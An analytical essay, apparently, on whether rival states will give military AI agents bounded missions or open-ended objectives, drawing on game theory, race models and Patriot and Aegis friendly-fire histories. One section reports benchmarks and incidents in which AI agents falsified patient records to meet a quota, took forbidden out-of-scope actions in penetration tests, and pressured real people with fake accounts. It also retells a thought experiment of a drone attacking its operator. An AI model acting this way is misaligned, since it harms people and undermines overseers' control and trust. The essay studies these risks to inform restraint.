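# State Security Competition and the Demand for Open-Ended AI Agents

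## Bounded missions and open-ended objectives

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it, and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or the controls of a vehicle. In current agents, a large language model does the planning. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) describe possible military roles for agents in intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and decision-making, but caution that many applications are still experimental.

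Governments that arm and spy partly because their rivals do will have to decide what goals to give AI agents. They could assign a bounded mission, which is a task with limits on its target, area, time, means and desired effect, and a condition that ends it. Or they could assign an open-ended objective, such as "maximize our advantage", which is never fully met, so more is always better. Fear of a less restrained rival may push armed forces, intelligence services and cyber operators towards open-ended objectives, or their own need for control may keep them to bounded missions.

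### Five limits and an ending

Armies have for decades used weapons that select their own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A sensor reading that fits a general target profile triggers the strike, so the user cannot know beforehand exactly what or whom the weapon will hit. Users compensate by restricting how the weapon is used. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2020), found that for every existing system a human sets where, when and for how long the weapon may operate, against which types of target and under what conditions. Some of these weapons also shut down, cancel the mission or destroy themselves outside those conditions. ICRC (2022) calls for similar international limits on target type, duration,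 geographical scope and scale, and for a human to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off.

Limits on target, area and time carry over directly to AI agents. Means and effect need to be specified more carefully for an agent than for a missile, which can act in only one way. An agent with network access might jam a radar, corrupt its software, cut its power supply or send its crew a forged order, and an instruction that doesn't specify the means permits all of these. The instruction also needs to set a maximum effect as well as a minimum, since a commander may want a radar disabled for an hour but the town's electricity still working afterwards.

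The contrast fits into two short formulas. Write $\pi$ for a plan, $\mathbb{E}[X(\pi)]$ for the effect one can expect from it, and $C$ for the set of plans that keep to the permitted targets, area, time and means. A bounded mission has the form

$$\text{find any } \pi \in C \text{ with } e_{\min} \le \mathbb{E}[X(\pi)] \le e_{\max}, \text{ then stop,}$$

and an open-ended objective has the form

$$\text{find the } \pi \text{ that maximizes } \mathbb{E}[X(\pi)].$$

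Any plan whose result falls within the target range satisfies the bounded mission, and a plan that would achieve twice as much is no better. Under the open-ended objective, a plan that achieves slightly more is always better than one that achieves slightly less, regardless of any losses that $X$ does not measure. Real orders can mix the two. "Sink as many ships as you can in this strait by Friday" has an area and a deadline but no level of success that counts as enough.

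Herbert Simon called settling for a good-enough result *satisficing*. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficer acts differently once it has reached the acceptable range, whereas a maximizer's choice does not depend on whether the target is still out of reach. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) describes Simon's account, in which the decision-maker examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. The standard for "satisfactory" rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

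A threshold alone does not bound a mission. A staff that raises the threshold after every success will end up close to maximizing. Setting the threshold too high has a similar result. In the model of *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, exploration never settles when the required level is out of reach. A bare floor ("at least $e$") still admits the most extreme plan available. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) treats such a floor as the special case in which the top of the acceptable range is the most that any plan could achieve. Demanding that success be as certain as possible also leaves the mission open-ended, because one more sensor or backup missile can usually add a little certainty. A bounded mission needs a ceiling on the effect and a stated level of confidence that counts as enough.

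### Autonomy and breadth of aim are separate axes

Most public debate about military AI concerns the human's role in the decision to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the usual terms as they apply to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on the loop*, it engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human *out of the loop*, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention. A presentation to a UN meeting from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2015), distinguishes "in" from "on" by whether the machine stops until someone tells it to continue.

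SIPRI gives examples of weapons with different degrees of human control. A robotic sentry gun detects a target, then passes control to a command centre, where a person decides whether to fire. An active protection system, which shoots down rockets aimed at a vehicle, works alone, though its operator can switch it off, while a landmine works without human supervision.

None of these terms describes what the machine is for. A sea mine waits on the seabed for weeks and explodes when a passing hull matches its trigger. No human takes part in that decision, but the mine's function is extremely narrow. By contrast, an agent that drafts campaign plans for a headquarters staff has a human in the loop, because an officer approves or rejects every draft. If the agent's standing instruction is to find ways of weakening the adversary across a whole region, however, its aim is very wide, and it will send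 the officer a steady stream of sensible-looking requests for more data, accounts and authority. Because the officer approves these requests one at a time, together they may add up to something that no one would have approved.

An essay in War on the Rocks argues that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it takes over. Rickli and Knappe list the complexity of an agent's goals and its independence in execution as separate components of agency. But the complexity of a goal doesn't determine whether it is open-ended. Evacuating an embassy is complicated but ends when the last person is out, while "sink as many ships as possible" is a simple goal with no endpoint.

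### One mission, written twice

Before aircraft cross defended territory, an air force usually tries to silence the radars and missile launchers on their route. The military term is suppression of enemy air defences. Suppose an air force hands the job to an agent that can task drones, jammers and cyber tools. The order could take either of these forms:

| | Bounded mission | Open-ended objective |
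|---|---|---|
| Target | Four identified radars and their launchers | Anything that helps the enemy threaten aircraft |
| Area | One coastal sector | Anywhere |
| Time | 02:00 to 02:40 | From now on |
| Means | Jamming and anti-radar missiles, no entry into civilian networks | Whatever works |
| Effect | No radar guides a missile onto the aircraft during the crossing | As little enemy air defence as possible |
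| Ending | The aircraft are clear, the time is up, or the commander recalls the force | None |

The open-ended version gives the agent reason to do many things that would be wasted effort under the bounded version once the aircraft have crossed. More drones and missiles always help, including those that other commanders need. Wider access also helps, because air defences depend on power stations, telephone exchanges, spare-parts factories and trained crews, and a plan that reaches all of them scores better than one that stops at the radars. The agent does better if it begins before the war and goes on after the aircraft are home. Recall hurts its results, because the enemy makes repairs while the agent sits idle.

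In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its operator. He soon said that he had misspoken and that the episode was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes his statement that the Air Force had never run it, so the story is not evidence about any real drone. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* identifies the drone's mission as air-defence suppression. In Hamilton's account, as PolitiFact relates it, a human gave the final go-ahead for each strike, but training had reinforced the destruction of missile sites, so the drone responded to a "no-go" by attacking the operator. After further training against killing the operator, it destroyed the communication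 tower instead. The story still illustrates that the two axes are distinct, since the imagined drone had a human in the loop and the trouble came from its objective.

### Why the same subgoals keep turning up

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the intermediate goals usually proposed: surviving, acquiring resources, gathering information, keeping options open and protecting the final goal from change. Tarsney groups most of them under power.

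The simplest case is an agent that ranks its options by expected results. Its position is worth as much as the best plan available from there. Extra options can raise that value but cannot lower it, because the agent can ignore them. An agent with an unlimited aim can nearly always use another option, while one with a bounded aim has no further use for options once the aim is met. Until then, even a modest errand gives an agent some reason to stay switched on, since, as Stuart Russell remarked, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

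Tarsney sees some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. Two courses of action may each open options that the other closes, in which case nobody can say which gives more power without knowing the agent's aim. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a different objection, that a subgoal's usefulness does not show that an agent will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that language models are not crude maximizers. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

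This is a good reply to anyone who treats an AI agent as a literal implementation of the second formula. A model trained on human writing draws on much more than the order itself when it follows one. But Thorstad's test measured how a model answers a question, not what agents do under pressure.

### A limit in the order and a limit in conduct

Two faults known from machine learning can make a system's behaviour differ from its orders. In *specification gaming*, a system scores well on its measure without achieving the purpose behind it. Thorstad cites an agent whose designers rewarded it for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants; it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored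 the chests when keys were plentiful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that better wording cannot completely prevent such differences, because errors of approximation, estimation and optimization make a trained model deviate from its objective, however well specified.

Thorstad is right that many of the classic examples come from very simple systems, but newer tests use language-model agents. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 office-like scenarios where a performance target conflicted with a stated rule. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model called the results of 25 other patients data-entry errors and overwrote them to meet the quota. The order had a threshold and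 a constraint, much like a bounded mission, and the model broke the constraint to reach the threshold. Across all scenarios, the share of runs with such violations ranged from 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20). Some models, asked afterwards, judged their own conduct unethical, which makes a correct answer to a moral question less reassuring.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested for what can be called scope overreach, which is action against targets, or by means, that the task did not authorize. It used 30 simulated penetration tests, in which a client hires someone to attack its systems and find weak points. One task asked the agent to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account could read a restricted ticket, and told it not to change who owned any ticket. An internal function let the account reassign the ticket to itself. In all 30 tasks, the agent could reach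 the goal only by taking a forbidden step like this one, and the eight models did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Caldwell and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because real work usually offers a permitted route as well. More capable models were not necessarily worse at keeping to scope. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on keeping to scope.

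Overreach also happens outside purpose-built tests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real-world cases. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a routine cyber evaluation in which agents with open internet access and some safety filters off took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst instance, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a human into approving it, though no real-world harm followed. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

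These were commercial models doing office and computer-security tasks, so the percentages do not transfer to weapons, but the results do show that a clear written limit can fail even when the task is small. Most limits on older autonomous weapons, such as a missile's fuel supply or a timer, worked regardless of any instruction. For a software agent, the nearest equivalents are network permissions, expiring credentials and an off switch that the agent cannot reach.

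### Four kinds of demand

A government that says it needs "more autonomy" may want any of four things.

A state may want AI agents that need less human involvement. A drone that has lost its radio link has to finish its mission without its operator, even if it is flying slowly towards a single fixed target. The Congressional Research Service says lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be used where communications are poor or absent. A state may also want agents that act sooner after detecting something. Defence against incoming missiles requires this speed, though crews still supervise the systems that provide it. Or it may want agents that take on wider tasks. An agent that keeps a division supplied for a month makes thousands of decisions about fuel, roads and repairs, but its task ends when the month does.

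A state may instead want an agent with an unlimited aim, such as putting its own side as far ahead as possible and keeping it there. But an army can want agents that are fully independent of operators, very fast and very broad in scope, and still want every mission to end.

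## The argument from rivals who might not hold back

A government that would prefer to give its AI agents only missions with a defined end may still decide that insisting on this is too risky. According to this argument, an agent that tries to gain as much as possible will gain more than one that stops once it has enough. A rival may already use such agents, or may start tomorrow, and outsiders cannot check which instructions the rival's agents follow. A state that keeps to bounded missions therefore risks falling behind one that doesn't. On this reasoning, restrained states will eventually either lose their position or start using open-ended agents themselves.

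The conclusion could be wrong even if every earlier step is right, because an agent with an open-ended objective may do its owner more harm than the advantage is worth.

### The security dilemma

The standard account of this kind of trap is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jervis (1978). In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and provoke a response, even if neither side is greedy. Some protection, like bars on a window, threatens only burglars. But before 1914 Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy also threatened every country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off.

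The dilemma can also expand an aim that started out limited. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that about every five years he found a new region that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. Nobody had fixed the area that Britain had to guard to protect India, even though the mission sounded limited.

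Two variables govern how badly the dilemma bites. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. The other is whether weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those that let it attack. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
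|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but all sides may be able to feel secure at once |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

AI agents belong in the top row because they have no visible feature that marks them as defensive. Jervis's clearest case of a defensive weapon is a fort, which cannot move to attack a neighbour. By contrast, the same AI model on the same computers can run a bounded mission or an open-ended one, and the difference may be a few lines of text. The column is harder to determine. Rickli and Knappe think autonomous cyber attacks could favour the offence if defences do not also become autonomous, but they add that the balance could tilt either way.

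A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can do as much harm as a real advantage. Before the First World War, most European leaders thought that attack had a large advantage, so each side saw strong reasons to mobilize first. In fact, trenches and machine guns favored defense. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

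### A two-state game

Suppose two states each choose between bounded missions and open-ended objectives for their agents. Each cell lists the payoff to "us" first and the payoff to the rival second. The figures are invented to show the logic.

| | Rival: bounded | Rival: open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Us: bounded** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Us: open-ended** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, we get 3 by holding back and 4 by maximizing. If the rival maximizes, we get 1 by holding back and 2 by maximizing. Maximizing therefore gains us 1 whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by maximizing, so trust does not solve the problem. Repetition can help, because each side then has future cooperation to lose. For the same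 reason, Jervis recommends splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little damage.

Officials can also reach the pessimistic answer by overlooking one of the possible outcomes. A 1903 British army memorandum weighed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

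So far the table leaves out the danger of loss of control, in which those responsible for a system can no longer correct or stop it in time. Suppose that an open-ended objective brings an extra probability $p$ of this, and that it would cost the state $L$. Switching now changes the expected payoff by

$$1 - pL,$$

so it pays only if $pL < 1$. With $L = 20$, it pays only if $p$ is below 5%. Above that level, the bounded mission is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a state can hold back without a treaty, an inspector or any trust. Below it, the original trap remains and both sides end up with $2 - pL$ each.

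States have to guess $p$, however. Suppose it is 8% but a government believes it is 2%. The government expects to gain 0.6 by switching and instead loses 0.6. If both governments make this mistake, each ends up with 0.4. If only one does, that state gets 2.4, less than the 3 it started with, and the careful state gets 1. The careful state should still hold back, because joining in would leave it with 0.4, but its leaders would have to defend that choice while visibly losing ground. Governments may also be slow to discover the mistake from experience. If each campaign carries an 8% risk, ten in a row have a 43% chance of passing without trouble.

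The calculation also goes wrong when much of the damage from an accident falls on others. Suppose that a loss of control does 20 units of damage, 5 to the state that caused it and 15 to its rival. The state now compares its gain of 1 with $5p$, so it will switch at any risk below 20%. At a risk of 10%, both states switch, and each bears an expected loss of 0.5 from its own agents and 1.5 from its rival's, which leaves them with nothing. Neither state can avoid the damage from its rival's agents by holding back, so that damage does not deter it from switching.

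Two open-ended agents working against each other might also be more dangerous than one alone. Rickli and Knappe cite the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, which temporarily wiped out about a trillion dollars, as an example of the sudden plunges that interacting trading algorithms can amplify. Suppose again that each state bears its own losses, but that the risk is 2% for a lone maximizer and 8% for each when both maximize. Maximizing alone is then worth 3.6, better than mutual restraint, but maximizing against a maximizer is worth 0.4, worse than giving way. These payoffs make it a game of Chicken, in which each side would back down if it were sure the other would not. Each therefore has a reason to look committed, and might advertise unrestrained agents that it does not have.

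### A race in which caution costs speed

In the two-state game, each state either holds back or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets restraint vary by degree in a model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The teams give up safety precautions rather than limits on a mission, but as in the two-state game, a competitor gets ahead by accepting more danger.

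Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. That team's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity between teams. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger $\mu$ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on taking fewer precautions.

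Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. On the other side, there was a $1/n$ chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when

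$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

Now suppose that all the competitors know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The two are equal at $s = \Delta/e$, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The leader can therefore be more careful when its lead is larger.

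There is also an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. With $\mu = 1.5$, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, a result Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. The exception is at low enmity, where knowing every team's strength can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own. When teams know their own capabilities, the extra danger also doesn't change who wins. In equilibrium the most capable team wins, as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions.

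This result is not a sound argument against inspecting a rival's AI. The teams in the model learn about each other's capability but not about each other's precautions, and inspectors would be trying to find out whether the other side is holding back. When each side is willing to cooperate if the other does, Jervis expects inspection to help, because it calms immediate fears and gives warning of later dangers. The model also has a single prize and a single winner. That may suit a race to AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, but an air force that is slightly behind in mission planning one year can usually catch up the next.

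### Does the wider aim win?

The first step in the argument, that unlimited optimization brings more power, has a long history in the study of politics. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the mid-twentieth century, thought that a rational statesman always strives for more power, which is an open-ended objective. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, disagrees, arguing that power is a possibly useful means and that states run risks when they have too much of it as well as too little.

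A state that gains too much power risks having others combine against it. Jervis observes that fear holds coalitions together better than hope of gain does, so single dominant states have waged most of the great campaigns of expansion, and coalitions have usually defended the existing order. Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany both lost to coalitions that formed in response to their conquests. But three of the coalitions against Napoleon fell apart before one succeeded, and both powers did enormous damage before they lost. These examples concern the aims of states. Agents with open-ended objectives have not yet fought a war against agents with bounded missions, so the claim that those with the wider aim would win is a guess.

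*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for a decisive advantage. The paper comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Many operations contain traps, moves that look attractive unless the planner calculates far enough ahead. Changes to supply routes are a typical example. A side that can see past a trap can set it for an opponent that cannot, so planning even slightly further ahead than an opponent might suddenly open up new options.

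That advantage comes from planning further ahead, though, not from having an open-ended objective. A chess program plans many more moves ahead than any human player, but its goal is met at checkmate. An air force could use a system that plans just as far ahead to silence four radars for forty minutes. An open-ended objective would help only where there are gains to be made outside the mission, such as by preparing access to networks that no current order covers.

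### Copying, countering and failing to absorb

Suppose one state did gain an edge this way. Neorealism, whose best-known proponent is Waltz, predicts that other states will balance against the leader or imitate it, because states that do neither risk elimination. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz 2010) finds that imitation is much less consistent than this. To adopt an innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organization able to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

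Aircraft carriers, for example, demand a great deal of both. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles rather than build their own. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons relied instead on an alliance with the United States. The dreadnought, the big-gun battleship that Britain introduced in 1906, helped Germany catch up because Germany had no large old fleet to remake or abandon. Horowitz extends the theory to suicide bombing, which long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted. Critics on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF object that he measures a group's flexibility by its age, when its size would be a better guide.

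Cost would be a weak barrier to open-ended agents, because a state that already has capable models can rewrite their instructions for almost nothing. The organizational barrier looks much higher. An agent that seeks advantage everywhere needs data, budgets and authority that belong to separate services, agencies and commanders, who rarely give them up willingly. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, since new capabilities are no use to a military that can't absorb them. If he is right, most armed forces will struggle to absorb even bounded agents for some years.

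Countering a rival's agents also changes the payoffs. A restrained state might protect its networks, plant false openings for the agents or keep its most important systems offline. If such measures raise its payoff against a maximizing rival from 1 to more than 2, holding back becomes the better reply.

### Rivals that were weaker than they looked

In the original game, a state switches whatever it believes about its rival. Its beliefs matter if the lone maximizer gets 3.5 instead of 4 and the expected harm from losing control, $pL$, is 0.7. Switching then loses 0.2 against a restrained rival and gains 0.3 against an unrestrained one, so a state gains on average only if the chance that its rival is unrestrained exceeds 40%. Both states now do best if both hold back, but either could start a race by wrongly putting that chance above 40%.

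The United States made two such estimates in the 1950s, one of which became known as the "bomber gap". At a Soviet air show in 1955, the number of bombers flying past alarmed American observers, though some of the planes had reportedly circled round and passed again. Intelligence analysts went on to forecast several hundred Soviet heavy bombers within a few years, and Congress voted extra money for American ones. From 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer aircraft than expected.

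Fear of a "missile gap" grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. American forecasts were for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence had satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high because it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think the resulting imbalance was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

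Photographs settled both disputes because bombers and launch pads are large and stand in the open. An agent's objective can't be photographed, so a similar mistake about AI might last much longer. States can also fear a rival too little. Jervis gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances and so armed too slowly.

Rickli and Knappe write that observers called the Chinese model DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment" when it appeared in January 2025. They describe a race between the United States and China, and between American companies, in which speed comes before safety, and they cite the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which describes a race for global dominance. The US military's AI strategy of January 2026 also emphasizes speed. This is good evidence that states feel pressure to field agents quickly, but much weaker evidence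 that they want to give those agents unlimited aims, since a hurried army may simply test its bounded agents less.

Rickli and Knappe also doubt that first adopters will necessarily benefit. If early agents have security holes, moving first could be a disadvantage, and "fast followers" who learn from the leader's mistakes could gain more. None of the senior experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident they could predict how AI will affect international security.

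Pruet and colleagues also consider how a nation losing an AI race might respond. In their scenario, the leading nation can either race ahead or agree to rough parity, while the other, which is permanently behind, can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme by force. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker nation has little reason to attack. If they arrive abruptly and could bring a decisive advantage, it may prefer a war now to a worse position later. In that case, a leader that pursues an unlimited advantage out of fear of its rival's actions could give that rival its strongest reason to attack.

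## Reaction time and the authority delegated to machines

Rivalry puts pressure on governments over years, but a ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Since the 1980s, armed forces have dealt with such short reaction times by widening delegated authority, meaning the set of decisions a commander lets a subordinate or a machine make without asking. Most weapons built for speed are still designed for very narrow purposes.

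### Where the time goes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air and missile defence, mostly on the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A Patriot engagement starts with detection, when the radar finds an object and the computer classes it as, say, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In identification, operators add information the radar cannot provide, such as that friendly jets are due home on that route. They then decide whether to fire, following their rules of engagement, which are the orders that specify when, where, against whom and how they may use force. In the last stage, action, the interceptor flies out, and an operator can still abort it.

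The radar and computer need very little time, and nobody can speed up the interceptor after launch. A commander therefore has to save time on the human steps, identification and decision. Patriot allows this by switching from semi-automatic mode, in which it holds fire until an operator authorizes the shot, to automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

Switching a weapon to automatic fire also hands much of the target identification to the computer. If the rule is to fire at everything the computer classes as a ballistic missile, that classification triggers the firing, and the operator can only interrupt it.

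### Twenty missiles in a minute

Suppose 20 missiles arrive within 60 seconds, and two operators need 10 seconds each to judge a target. With $k$ operators, $t$ seconds per target and a window of $T$ seconds, the crew can clear

$$\frac{kT}{t} = \frac{2 \times 60}{10} = 12$$

missiles, which leaves eight unanswered. Four operators could clear all 20, and so could two with better displays who needed only six seconds per target. But an attacker can defeat either remedy by sending more missiles.

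Letting the system fire unless an operator vetoes the shot helps less than it seems to, because an operator who needs 10 seconds to judge whether to fire needs about as long to judge whether to veto. The system would engage all 20 missiles, eight of them without human review.

The commander can instead make part of the decision in advance. The order might let the system fire without operator approval, for one minute only, at anything that flies in low and fast from the seaward sector and gives no friendly signal. If at least eight of the 20 missiles fit that description, the operators have time to handle the rest. Before giving the order, the commander can check that no friendly aircraft will cross the sector in that minute. The system has much more independence under this order, but its task is still to stop those missiles from hitting those ships.

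### Phalanx and Aegis

The closest real weapon to this example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it autonomously searches for, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. It deals with missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes such guns as a last protection when impact is seconds away, built to respond faster than people can. Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so continuous fire empties it in about 21 seconds.

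Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, defends a much larger area. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Crews choose how much to delegate to it. They can write rules in advance that pair a type of target with a response, and in the most automatic setting Aegis fires on any target that matches a rule unless someone stops it.

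Keeping a person involved does not guarantee a better decision. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. In December 2024, during Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F, whose crew survived. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the Navy attributed the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group, and sailors on the cruiser who did not challenge it forcefully enough.

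### Patriot's two friendly shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had failed without warning the crew, and the Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal.

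A human crew fired that missile. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for the computer to reclassify it. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board thought the rules themselves were too weak.

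Accounts differ on the second shootdown, that of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before any launch after the Tornado shootdown, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired automatically. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary also says that two batteries and the centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that each matching report made the others more confident.

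The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war, in which Patriots faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken shots amount to about one per 20,000 flights. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by US units, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. When real targets are this rare, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of the shots wrong. This problem is much smaller for a one-minute authorization in a sector cleared of friendly aircraft than for one that runs for weeks over a busy airfield.

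Patriot gained its authority gradually. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to authorize every shot, and its apparent success increased trust in it. Tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in 1992, but the warning had no effect. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces many such accidents to the way militaries buy software. If operators can comment only during final testing, they find faults too late to change the basic design.

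After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Units then needed the Air Force's permission for each launch, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. The episode is good evidence that armed forces will take authority back from a machine that kills their own people, even during a war and even when doing so somewhat weakens their defence.

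### When speed widens the task

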